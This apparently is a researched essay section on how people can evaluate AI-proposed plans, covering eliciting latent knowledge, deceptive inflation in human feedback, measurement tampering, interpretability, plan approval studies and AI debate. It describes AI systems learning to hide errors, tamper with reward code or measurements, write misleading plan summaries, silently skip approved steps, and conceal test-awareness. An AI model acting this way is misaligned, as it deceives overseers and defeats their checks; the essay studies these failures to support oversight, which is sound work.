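Nobody has shown that an honest reporter, or direct translator, is always simpler than a human simulator. A direct translator has to convert everything the predictor represents into human terms, while a human simulator has to reproduce human reasoning. Which is simpler may depend on how much the predictor's representation of the world differs from a human's. Christiano and colleagues examine several ways of penalizing dishonest reporters during training and argue that training could still produce a human simulator despite all of them.

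Developers can also try to improve the evaluator. The theorem requires some situation in which the evaluator would be wrong, and better instruments or advice can make such situations rarer. Friedl and colleagues use the discovery of Neptune to show how a latent variable can become observable. In 1846, the astronomer Johann Galle pointed a telescope where others had calculated that an unseen planet must be, and found it. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe everything they want to know.

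### Rewarding whatever looks best

An AI system doesn't have to be very capable to learn to fool its evaluator. In a 2017 experiment, people chose between video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to appear to grasp the object by hovering between it and the camera.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed mathematically what happens when people give feedback after seeing only part of what an AI system did. Let s be what really happened, G(s) its true value, and o what the person saw. If B(s | o) is the probability that the person gives to s after seeing o, the value that the person assigns is

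Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback treats the evaluator's judgment of an outcome as its true value, so it trains the system to produce whatever looks best to the evaluator.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with an error message is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Not trying is worth 0. The average value of trying is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 if the assistant shows its errors and 0 if it hides them.

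But a user who sees no message might think there is only a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure, and a 90% chance that it never tried. A hidden failure then appears to be worth 0.1 × −6 = −0.6, and the average apparent value of hiding errors is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7. With these numbers, training will favour hiding errors unless the user thinks there is at least a five-in-six chance that a missing message means a hidden failure.

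Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The system makes people overestimate its results more than the best possible system would, and looks better because of it. The opposite problem, *overjustification*, arises when people are too suspicious and the system spends effort proving that it did well. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who uses a whole weekly meeting to describe last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In their second software example, the assistant prints a long log that the user does not want, because a user who saw no log would assume nothing had happened.

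They prove that if no behaviour is both the best and the best-looking, training will produce at least one of the two problems. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. In small simulations, the assistant stopped hiding errors exactly at the point they predicted.

Correcting for what people cannot see only partly solves the problem. If developers knew exactly what a person believes after each observation, they could work backwards from the person's choices to their values. But a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so developers can learn only the average value of the two cases from the feedback, not how much the person minds the hiding. The correction led to the best behaviour in three of four tests with simulated people, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the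 fourth test, the assistant kept hiding errors.

The simulations are simple, and the theory assumes that what people see depends on events and not on what the AI system tells them. It therefore leaves out misleading reports. Lang and colleagues mention a system that manages someone's savings and reports gains that do not exist. Such reports may matter more for plans, because an AI system that proposes a plan usually also writes the summary that people read before approving it.

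### Describing a better evaluator

Harris and colleagues tried to make use of flawed feedback by telling the model how flawed that feedback is. In their method, *evaluation-conditioned training*, each training example describes the evaluator who will judge the answer. In deployment, developers give the model a description of a better evaluator than any in training. The researchers hope the model has learned how its answers should depend on the evaluator and can extend that pattern to the better one.

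In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on left- or right-leaning political articles, each labeled with its slant. They then asked the model for articles with the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training. An AI grader rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training on the same articles without labels. Training with randomly shuffled labels gave 49.4%, so the content of the labels mattered. But before this training, the model scored 82.0% when asked to be unbiased, so the method undid only part of the harm done by the slanted articles.

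In the other experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to say whether it was right. Training rewarded the model for agreeing with wrong answers, and a label stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the label described an evaluator who could not be swayed, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs. The model learned to follow the label in six of them and remained as agreeable as the original model in the other three.

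Both experiments tested things the researchers could check. In the arithmetic task, the model had to choose between a sum it could probably work out and the answer the user wanted. An undetectable theft would be a harder test. Neither experiment can show whether a model given a description of an all-knowing evaluator reports what it believes or guesses what people imagine such an evaluator would say.

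### Detecting tampered measurements

A plan involves *measurement tampering* if it makes the measurements look good without producing the result they are supposed to measure. The SmartVault does this when it shows a false picture, and an agent in a later Google DeepMind experiment learned to do it by blocking a camera. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models trained on tasks that let them earn reward through minor cheating, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to alter the code that determined their own reward, although this tampering was not part of the original tasks.

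Tampering is easiest to detect when the measurements disagree, as when two cameras show the diamond and a third shows an empty pedestal. In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues built four sets of text examples to test detection methods on the harder case, in which every measurement looks good. A method has to determine whether the desired result really occurred. It can use the internal activity of a model that has learned to predict the measurements, as the reporter does in the SmartVault. The methods they tried beat simple baselines on most of the sets but still made many errors.

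Researchers can run such tests because they know the right answers and hide them from the detection method. The tests measure how well the method finds tampering that somebody understands. An evaluator who relies on the method for a new kind of plan has to assume that it will work equally well on tampering nobody has thought of.

### Reading a model's predictions from its internal activity

Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out what a neural network is doing from its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Harris and colleagues cite studies that found signals in these numbers indicating whether a statement is true, even when the model's output is misleading. In another study, from 2023, researchers trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on the activations, could still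 usually recover the right answer, so the models still represented the truth while stating something false.

A probe has the same weakness as the reporter because it also needs training examples with known answers. It might learn to detect what is true or what people think is true, and the two are the same in examples that people labelled correctly. Looking inside the model helps only if researchers can tell which of the two the probe detects.

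Some newer tools do not need labelled answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes training two copies of a model together. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Both are rewarded according to how accurate the reconstruction is, so a useful description has to carry information about what the model was computing.

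When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, these descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested and did not say so. The researchers confirmed such findings by other means, such as changing the prompt. However, the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a description could mislead a person and still contain what the second model needs for the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions did become more informative as training went on.

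Other tools look for the intermediate conclusions in a model's reasoning. A language model computes its answer in a series of layers, and Anthropic's "Jacobian lens" lists the concepts that the model represents partway through. In preliminary results published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found that an improved version identifies these intermediate steps more reliably by discarding groups of activations that give poor readings. If a model considering a protein worked out that it would bind to heart muscle before recommending it, a tool like this might reveal that step.

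Researchers have become less confident that they can explain everything a model does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described how Google DeepMind's team had turned from that goal to solving practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

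The need for such tools is growing because newer models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

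Most of this work aims to detect when models are misbehaving or treating a situation as a test. An evaluator of plans needs the model's forecast of what the plan will do, which is harder to confirm. If a reading indicates that a model is treating its prompt as an experiment, researchers can make the prompt look less like one and see whether the reading changes. With a forecast of heart damage, they could alter the relevant activations and see whether the model recommends a different medicine. A different recommendation would show that the forecast influences the model's advice, but researchers would still need patient outcomes or further experiments to learn whether the forecast is right.

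Developers also have to be careful about training a model on what these tools find. Shah and colleagues warn that if a monitor's output is used in the reward, the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it. A model that loses reward whenever a tool detects a forecast of harm could learn to choose safer plans, but it could also learn to represent the harm in a way the tool cannot read.

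## Asking people to approve a plan before it runs

Developers can have an AI system show its plan and let a person decide whether to go ahead, instead of trying to extract what the system knows. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out this idea in detail in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) for concentrating on AI systems that act on their own. In the part of his critique reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he uses Google Maps as his model. Google Maps scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called a system like this a *tool*, and called a system that carries out the best-scoring action itself an *agent*.

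He had already written the idea out as a short program in a 2011 conversation with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. The program does four things:

1. It turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score.
2. It predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data.
3. It scores the predicted outcomes and keeps the action with the highest score.
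4. It reports that action to the user.

An agent and a tool would share the first three steps, but the agent would then carry out the action. The tool's report would break the action into parts and show what is likely to happen at different times and under different assumptions. It would also list other actions that scored well. The user would then check the tool's forecast against their own.

Karnofsky thought this design was much safer because nothing in it maximizes the user's approval. The tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong action first, but nothing would lead it to display the result deceptively. Similarly, if it needed more data, it could recommend collecting them and explain why. People could stop reviewing a particular kind of request once experience had shown that it worked as intended.

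### What the report would have to explain

Yudkowsky replied that the program's hardest parts were still unexplained, namely how it would understand what the user wants, predict outcomes, find good actions without trying them all, and explain the result. The first three are difficult for any advanced AI system, so a tool would need much of the same safety research as an agent.

Finding good actions can be hard even when predicting their outcomes is easy. Anyone can work out where a sequence of moves leaves a Rubik's Cube, but finding a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves took about thirty years of mathematics and programming. Yudkowsky concluded that a system that plans better than people would have to do original research, which would make it very different from a route planner.

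The reporting step matters most to an evaluator. Suppose Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, advises a player to move a pawn, and the player asks why. The true answer is a search tree of billions of possible move sequences, ending in positions that a formula has rated. Or suppose a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer. Yudkowsky pointed out that people could not even verify for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted. Biologists can now check much better how it would fold, but they still cannot tell from the sequence whether it cures cancer.

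The user could ask for plans that people can understand, but then someone has to define "understandable", and the system has one more thing to optimize. Yudkowsky adapted an example from a reader in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide in despair. This meets the request, since the prediction was accurate, the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. If developers score the system by the final outcome instead of by how accurately the user understands the plan, the system might tell the user something false that leads to the outcome it rates as good. Yudkowsky's point was that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and a safe program would need a precise definition of it. He did not say that any particular failure was certain.

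### What the program predicts

A commenter on Karnofsky's text points out that the prediction step is ambiguous. The program could predict what would happen if people carried out an action, or what would happen if it displayed that action to them. Which of these it predicts determines whether it gains anything by being persuasive.

Suppose the program's own scoring gives a plan the value V if people carry it out and 0 if they don't. Let q be the probability that people approve the plan after reading its description. A program that predicts the effects of carrying out plans ranks them by V. A program that predicts the effects of displaying them ranks each combination of plan and description by

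q × V

Suppose a program's scoring values one plan at 10 but leaves out damage the plan would do that users care about. An accurate description would win approval 20% of the time, for a score of 2. A description that omits the damage would win approval 90% of the time, for a score of 9. A harmless plan worth 5, which people would approve 95% of the time, scores 4.75. The second program therefore picks the damaging plan and the misleading description, although nobody told it to deceive. The first program also picks the damaging plan, but hiding the damage would not raise its score, so an accurate report would usually lead the user to reject the plan.

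Karnofsky clearly had the first program in mind. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested building it to plan for an imaginary user who always does what it recommends, so that it gains nothing from persuasion. The goal still has to be right, however. The same reader noted that a program asked to make its user happy would recommend taking drugs.

Training can also reintroduce persuasion. If developers reward a system whenever people approve its plans, they reward it for a high q, whatever the original program was meant to predict.

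### Summaries and previews

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that writing good summaries was nearly the entire problem. A disastrous plan would not look disastrous, because it would probably be a long list of instructions such as running a program, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician. People would therefore have to judge it by the system's summary. If developers rewarded summaries that people later agreed were good, the highest-scoring plan might be one that altered people's minds until they agreed.

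Armstrong argued that people also could not train the system by choosing the better of two summaries, because they would not know what either one summarized. They could start with small problems whose plans they understood, but accurate summaries of those plans would not guarantee accurate summaries of plans they could not follow. Christiano and colleagues later met the same difficulty with their reporter for the SmartVault.

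Armstrong found one real difference between a tool and an agent. A plan that began with a series of murders would not work for a tool, because the people carrying it out would notice and stop. A tool that selects plans for their success can therefore propose only plans that people won't stop before it is too late. Nobody has a reason to stop many of these plans, but others cause harm that appears late. Armstrong concluded that a highly intelligent tool would be only slightly safer than an agent.

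Some readers objected that he had imagined a much more powerful and less transparent system than Karnofsky had. Another pointed out that the need for approval could also improve the plans, since a plan that people reject achieves nothing.

Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky using the example of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky had observed that AIXI predicts only its future sensory input, by combining a huge number of programs whose internal workings nobody has labelled. A user who asked it about an outcome would get something like predicted camera images. Karnofsky accepted that turning such predictions into a readable report sounds very difficult in the abstract, but he said that ordinary software developers had repeatedly solved problems of this kind. Google Maps, for example, works from limited data and doesn't reason the way its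 users do, yet they can still use its output.

Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple to support that conclusion. He compared it with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. That entry blended 107 algorithms, so working out why it made a given prediction would be much harder.

Route planning is also unusually well suited to human approval, and it has three advantages that someone approving a new medicine lacks. The map shows the roads the user will drive on, a bad route usually adds only a few minutes, and regular users find out within the hour whether the prediction was right.

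The two men also disagreed about whether people would be content with tools. Karnofsky noted that nearly all software could run as a tool. Yudkowsky answered that a car corrects a skid without waiting for the driver's approval, and that trading programs act within microseconds. Developers have since built many AI agents, but many coding agents have a "plan mode", in which the agent describes its intended changes and waits for permission.

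Nick Bostrom described this combination in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's notes on the book, he distinguishes a *genie*, which carries out a command and waits for the next, from a *sovereign*, which pursues its objectives without waiting. Either could preview its actions before taking them. A preview is useful only if the system then does what it described. Karnofsky's tool avoids this problem by leaving the execution to people.

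Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification*, from a website on which Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment, defines what approval would have to achieve. It concerns a general AI system that carries out limited tasks. From the user's examples, instructions and answers:

- the system must be able to identify outcomes in which the task is done;
- it must be able to find an acceptable plan for reaching one of them without bad side effects;
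- the user must be able to verify, by asking further questions, that the plan really is acceptable.

Under the definition, the plan only has to be acceptable, not the best one, so the system can search less hard and exploit fewer errors in its world model. The user doesn't have to understand every step, but must be able to rely on the system's answers to questions about the plan. If someone asks whether a medicine will damage patients' hearts, a "no" is of little use unless the system knows the answer and gives it honestly, or the user can test the claim. Arbital presents this as a problem to be solved and doesn't offer a method.

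### Bad plans that look good

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people can tell good plans from bad ones. They analysed results from 248 people, recruited online, who worked with an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Its plans for setting an alarm, booking a flight and organising a trip to Japan were correct, but those for exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair had flaws. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plans, correct the assistant as it worked, do both or do neither. Everyone had to say whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result.

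People who could not edit the plans trusted the flawed ones 79% to 97% of the time and the correct ones 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the task and the group. The average was 87% for both, so their trust did not indicate which plans were flawed.

A flawed plan could still produce the right result. In the fully automatic version, the credit card plan worked 78% of the time. The currency plan is a clearer test because it never produced the right result without editing. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the assistant could take only one action per step. Even so, 80% to 89% of participants trusted the plan.

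Editing the plan raised the success rate in the currency task only from zero to between 10% and 13%. In the alarm task, where the original plan was correct, people who could edit it made it worse on average, and success fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. He and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the flawed plans because the plans were clearly organised and covered most of what the task required. One participant found planning difficult and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

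The participants were not experts, and they could earn only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. Newer models would also make fewer of these mistakes. But that could make review harder, because people who rarely see a bad plan have less practice at recognising one and less reason to look for one.

Professionals may do better, but approval rates alone cannot show it. HULA, a software development system described by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, asks engineers to approve a list of planned file changes before it writes any code. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) report in *WAYPOINT* that, in real use, engineers approved 82% of the plans HULA successfully generated. Careful engineers would approve 82% of the plans if that many were good, but engineers could also reach that rate without reading them. Distinguishing these cases would require knowing how often the engineers approved bad plans.

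Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review plans. Six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or passing them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One had got so used to an agent's requests for confirmation that they pressed "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Quick review was often reasonable, because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. Approving plans this quickly would be dangerous if nobody could undo them, because approval would then be the last check.

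### Good plans that are not followed

Approving a good plan does not ensure that the assistant will carry it out correctly. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the assistant worked from a plan with the highest quality rating in 717 tasks, but 235 of them (33%) still ended with a wrong result. Nearly all of these failures happened because the assistant supplied a wrong detail, such as an incorrect value, or could not produce a valid action.

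GPT-3.5-turbo was a weak model, but stronger agents also depart from their plans. Liu and colleagues, cited by Felder and colleagues, analyzed 16,991 records of programming agents at work and found that the agents often deviated from the plans they had been given. Good plans helped the agents fix more software problems, and poor plans were worse than none.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that, when reviewing an agent's work, they relied heavily on its plan as a faithful record of what it had done. One developer, who just looked at the plan and objected if something seemed wrong, said, "I don't care what it does in between." Checking only the plan saves a lot of reading, but it works only if the agent keeps to the plan.

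Most of the developers rarely watched their agents work, so they could not have noticed a deviation while it was happening. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this may be because the developers gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so these habits may be less common elsewhere. Some developers were much stricter, and one approved every line of code.

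Felder and colleagues built a system called Waypoint to make plans easier to question and deviations easier to find. It lets a developer comment on parts of a plan, reject an assumption and add tests that the finished work must pass. The agent then revises the plan and starts work only once the developer accepts it. As it works, the agent records evidence that it has met each condition it can check itself.

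In a test of Waypoint, 16 developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with their coding agent's ordinary plan mode. Half used Claude Sonnet 5 and half used GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without human help.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing and revising | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
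| Questions, requests and endorsements | 54 | 83 |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Developers' requirements that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

The last row counts requirements that developers added, that appeared in the accepted plan, and that the researchers could trace into the finished work. Six of the seven failures in ordinary plan mode involved tests, final checks or a promised step-by-step delivery that never happened. For example, one developer asked the agent to compare the finished work with every requirement in the original request. The agent agreed and included this in its plan, but finished without doing it.

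Felder and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures too closely, because developers asked for different things in the two conditions. Waypoint also gave the agents extra instructions for carrying out plans, which may explain more of the difference than the review did.

It is also unclear how much the reviews improved the software. All 32 finished features passed every test of the required behaviour, but so did all 16 that agents wrote without any plan. The tests were incomplete. One agent in the ordinary plan mode passed them all without making the website and mobile app changes in its plan. Anyone who looked only at the accepted plan and the test results would have missed this omission.

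Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes, rating their willingness at 3.88 out of 5 compared with 3.38. But they did not do significantly better in a short quiz about the software and their plan. With only 16 developers and three questions per plan, the quiz could have missed a real improvement. Still, evaluators can become more confident in a plan, and therefore more likely to approve it, without any measurable gain in understanding.

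People also deviate from what was approved. For example, a regulator may approve a medicine for one group of patients, and doctors may then prescribe it to others. Some deviations are sensible, because people learn things during the work that nobody knew when the plan was approved. Felder and colleagues recommend asking for approval again whenever a plan's scope, assumptions or supporting evidence change.

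### Harm below the level of detail shown

A plan can be correct, and an agent can follow it, but the harm can lie in something the plan leaves out. He and colleagues gave the plan for the Japan trip their highest rating, but in one step the assistant had to choose from several suggested itineraries, and it usually chose one that did not match the user's request. Only about 6% of the fully automatic attempts succeeded. Success rose to about 23% when people could correct the assistant as it worked, but not edit the plan, because they could see the actual choice, which was not in the plan.

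More detail does not always help, because the person approving the plan has to read it. One participant in the same experiment called the plans "far, far too detailed". A practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues would read at most a page before accepting a plan, and later lost 30 minutes because of a section they had skipped. Summarising a plan requires a judgement about which details matter, and the AI system makes that judgement if it writes the summary.

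Some of the missing details are facts that the AI system never found. One practitioner described a plan that depended on connecting two systems, which a network restriction made impossible. The restriction was documented deep in another team's wiki. A second practitioner said that some restrictions existed only "in someone's head". A reader from outside the team could not have detected such a problem from the plan's wording.

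Waypoint deals with this by making the agent list the assumptions that matter and label the support for each one. The support may be evidence the agent has seen in the code, the word of a named source, or a particular test the agent intends to run. If the agent has none of these, it must say that it is merely asserting the assumption and explain what would happen if the assumption were false. It must also list what it examined and what it could not reach.

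Such labels would distinguish the claims about the new medicine quite well. The claim that the DNA sequence encodes the intended protein would have evidence behind it, and the claim that the protein binds its target would have a planned test. The claim that it does no damage to the heart after three years would be a bare assertion, so a reviewer could see at once where to ask for trials. But the labels cover only the assumptions that the agent has noticed and chosen to report, so the list would not mention the heart if the agent had never considered it.

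### Approving a plan whose effects nobody can foresee

Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he had tried to describe precisely what is gained when a person approves an AI system's suggestion, but had not made much progress. An example gives part of the answer. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful in ways a careful reader could see, 100 are harmful in ways nobody could foresee by reading them, and 800 are harmless. A perfect reviewer rejects the first 100. Of the 900 that remain, 100 are harmful, so review has reduced the share of harmful plans from 20% to 11%, and more careful reading cannot reduce it further.

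Even this gain may not last if developers train the system on the reviewer's decisions. The system will learn to stop proposing plans with visible harm. It may replace them with harmless plans or with plans whose harm is hidden. The reviewer will approve all 1,000 plans in both cases, but in the second, 20% of them will be harmful again.

The developers in these studies worked under much better conditions than someone judging a medicine. Most of the effects they cared about were inside the software, they could run tests within minutes, and they could usually undo a mistake. A new protein can be described perfectly and made exactly as described, and still injure patients because of a process in the body that neither the reviewer nor the AI system understands.

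A reviewer can still contribute knowledge that the system lacks. Someone on the other team could have rejected the impossible software plan in seconds. The owner of the café chain may know that a rival has just borrowed heavily and would fight a price cut. The best reviewer may therefore be someone with local knowledge rather than an expert on AI. People may defer to the system in areas they don't know well. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that with a software library he had never used, he usually had to trust the model.

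Reviewers can also approve a smaller version of the plan, such as a price cut in three branches or a trial with 18 patients. They then have to decide only whether this test is worth running and whether they could accept its worst plausible result. Because the system's predictions are written in the plan, reviewers can compare them with the results before approving anything larger.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) recommends a similar rule for AI agents in general. Developers should let an agent do more only as evidence accumulates that people can detect its failures, recover from them and keep its authority within limits. That evidence should come from sources other than the agent's account of its work. A plan and its summary are part of that account, so a reviewer who has read only those has no independent evidence about the result.

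This approach fails when people can neither try a plan on a small scale nor reverse it. The reviewer can check the plan for obvious harm and add what they know about the circumstances. Beyond that, they have only a forecast, which is no more reliable than their understanding of the opaque steps or their reasons for trusting the system that proposed the plan.

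## Checking a plan with other AI systems or a formal model of the world

A reviewer who cannot foresee a plan's effects could ask for help from another AI system, which might know as much biology as the one that wrote the plan. They could also ask for a proof that the plan is safe. Researchers have worked out both ideas in some detail, mostly to deal with deception and hidden mistakes. They have paid less attention to steps that neither people nor the AI systems understand.

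### Supervisors that learn from the same data

Christiano described a simple form of AI-assisted review in a 2022 conversation with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. One AI system, the planner, proposes plans. Another, the supervisor, answers people's questions about them, such as what will happen to the temperature in a room if someone turns on a machine. A good answer might be a 30% chance that the temperature falls and a 70% chance that it stays the same. People use these answers to decide how much to reward the planner. They also question the supervisor about its answers and reward it when they judge the answers accurate.

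The planner and the supervisor learn from the same data and can be two outputs of one network. If the planner runs an experiment, the supervisor also gets the result. Christiano wants the supervisor's answers to be at least as accurate as the beliefs the planner acts on.

Alfour worried that the planner would learn to plan further ahead than the supervisor could judge. Suppose the supervisor can judge effects up to a day ahead, and the planner learns to avoid plans that look bad within that day. If the planner then becomes able to plan years ahead, it could propose something that goes wrong much later, and the supervisor would not detect the problem. Christiano asked how the planner would have gained this ability. It might have learned to reason from known facts, or to chain many short predictions together, but the supervisor could learn to do the same from the same data. Alfour suggested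 several mechanisms, but Christiano did not think any of them would help only the planner.

This is a good reply for what the planner itself knows, provided the supervisor reports what it knows instead of what people find convincing. It doesn't help with a step that both systems misunderstand. Christiano made much the same point to Alfour, saying he was worried about whether AI systems would use whatever they knew against people, not about whether they forecast accurately.

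The planner and the supervisor can share mistakes, just as world models trained on the same faulty data can. A supervisor with different data might catch these mistakes, but it would lack some of the planner's information.

### Following one disputed claim

A supervisor might also miss problems because it has no particular reason to look for them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to supply the reason by making two AI systems compete:

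1. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person decides which system made the most useful true statements.
4. That system wins, and the other loses.

In one of their examples, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to know about passports, but doesn't have to compare everything about Alaska and Bali.

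Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If they are, a short debate can settle a question whose full answer would be far too long to read. Suppose Alice claims to know how a simulation ends after a million steps. She states the final result and the simulation's state halfway through. If the result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

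A debate about the new medicine could narrow in the same way to one step between the DNA sequence and the patient. The judge can check the laboratory's report if Alice and Bob disagree about whether the protein is pure, but has nothing to check if they disagree about whether it will damage the heart after three years. Irving and colleagues compare this to debating whether a coin landed heads when nobody reveals the coin.

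They also found a problem with chance events. Suppose Alice makes a twenty-step forecast and at each step picks an outcome with a 30% probability. No single step looks suspicious, but the probability of the whole sequence is about one in 29 billion. Bob could answer with another plausible sequence that ends differently, but a dishonest debater could use the same trick against a reasonable forecast. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later introduced debates that can check AI systems whose behaviour is partly random, but the debaters have to write out their whole argument instead of only the disputed part.

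When nobody knows the answer, the best result is for a debater to say so. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who successfully argues that the question cannot be settled. For the medicine, the evaluator would then know which link needs an experiment. Judges have to be careful, though, because debate becomes useless if pleading ignorance always wins. Developers would notice if debaters always pleaded ignorance, but they might not notice if debaters sounded sure of things that nobody knew.

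### Mistakes that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests in which people debated physics questions before human judges. In these tests, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge could not tell the two situations apart. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

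Suppose an argument depends on all 1,000 of its claims, and one is false. If Bob does not know which one, he has to guess at every split, and the debate has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending on the false claim. A judge who checks ten claims at random has a 1% chance of finding it. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to contain one such mistake, finding ten correct claims raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to only 50.25%. The judge would have to check 950 claims to have a 95% chance of catching the mistake.

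An argument that can survive a few mistakes is much easier to check. If an argument with 1,000 claims fails only when at least 100 of them are false, then checking 30 claims at random has about a 96% chance of finding a false one when the argument fails. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted for arguments short enough or robust enough to check in this way, but they believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

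Part of the difficulty is that experts can have good reason to be 90% sure of something that they can't justify to a layperson step by step. Their confidence comes from having seen many similar cases. An AI system that has learned from millions of proteins may be in the same position. If it has to turn its intuition into a long chain of simple claims, it may be unable to find a mistake even though it knows the conclusion is wrong.

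### Putting probabilities on the claims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side does not have to find the mistake. Alice becomes the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*:

1. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims that together support it.
2. Bob estimates how likely the smaller claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
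3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains if Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named and loses if it is wrong in the other direction. The amount depends on the size of the error. Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and nobody knows which. Bob can say that the conclusion is false, and that each claim on its own is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks a claim and calls Bob's estimate too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

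0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She therefore gains nothing on average by hiding a mistake that she can't find herself.

Unfortunately, Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument. He could give each of ten true claims a 90% probability and still insist that the conclusion is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by assuming *stability*, which means that small doubts about the claims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If the answer to each claim changes with a probability of at most ε, the answer to the main question may change with a probability of at most

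ρ × ε

where ρ is a fairly small number. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be overturned before they stopped being a majority, so ρ is 4.

A conclusion that depends on twenty claims all being true has a ρ of 20, so a 5% doubt about each can make it unreliable, as in the earlier chain of twenty predictions. A high ρ also slows training, because the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. Three rounds would take on the order of 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 8,000 when ρ is 20.

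Many plans resemble the chain more than the collection of studies. A protein that folds badly will probably not bind its target, however well everything else goes. Developers can sometimes make a plan more stable by adding backups, such as a second candidate medicine, but they can't add a backup for everything the plan depends on, such as a patient's heart.

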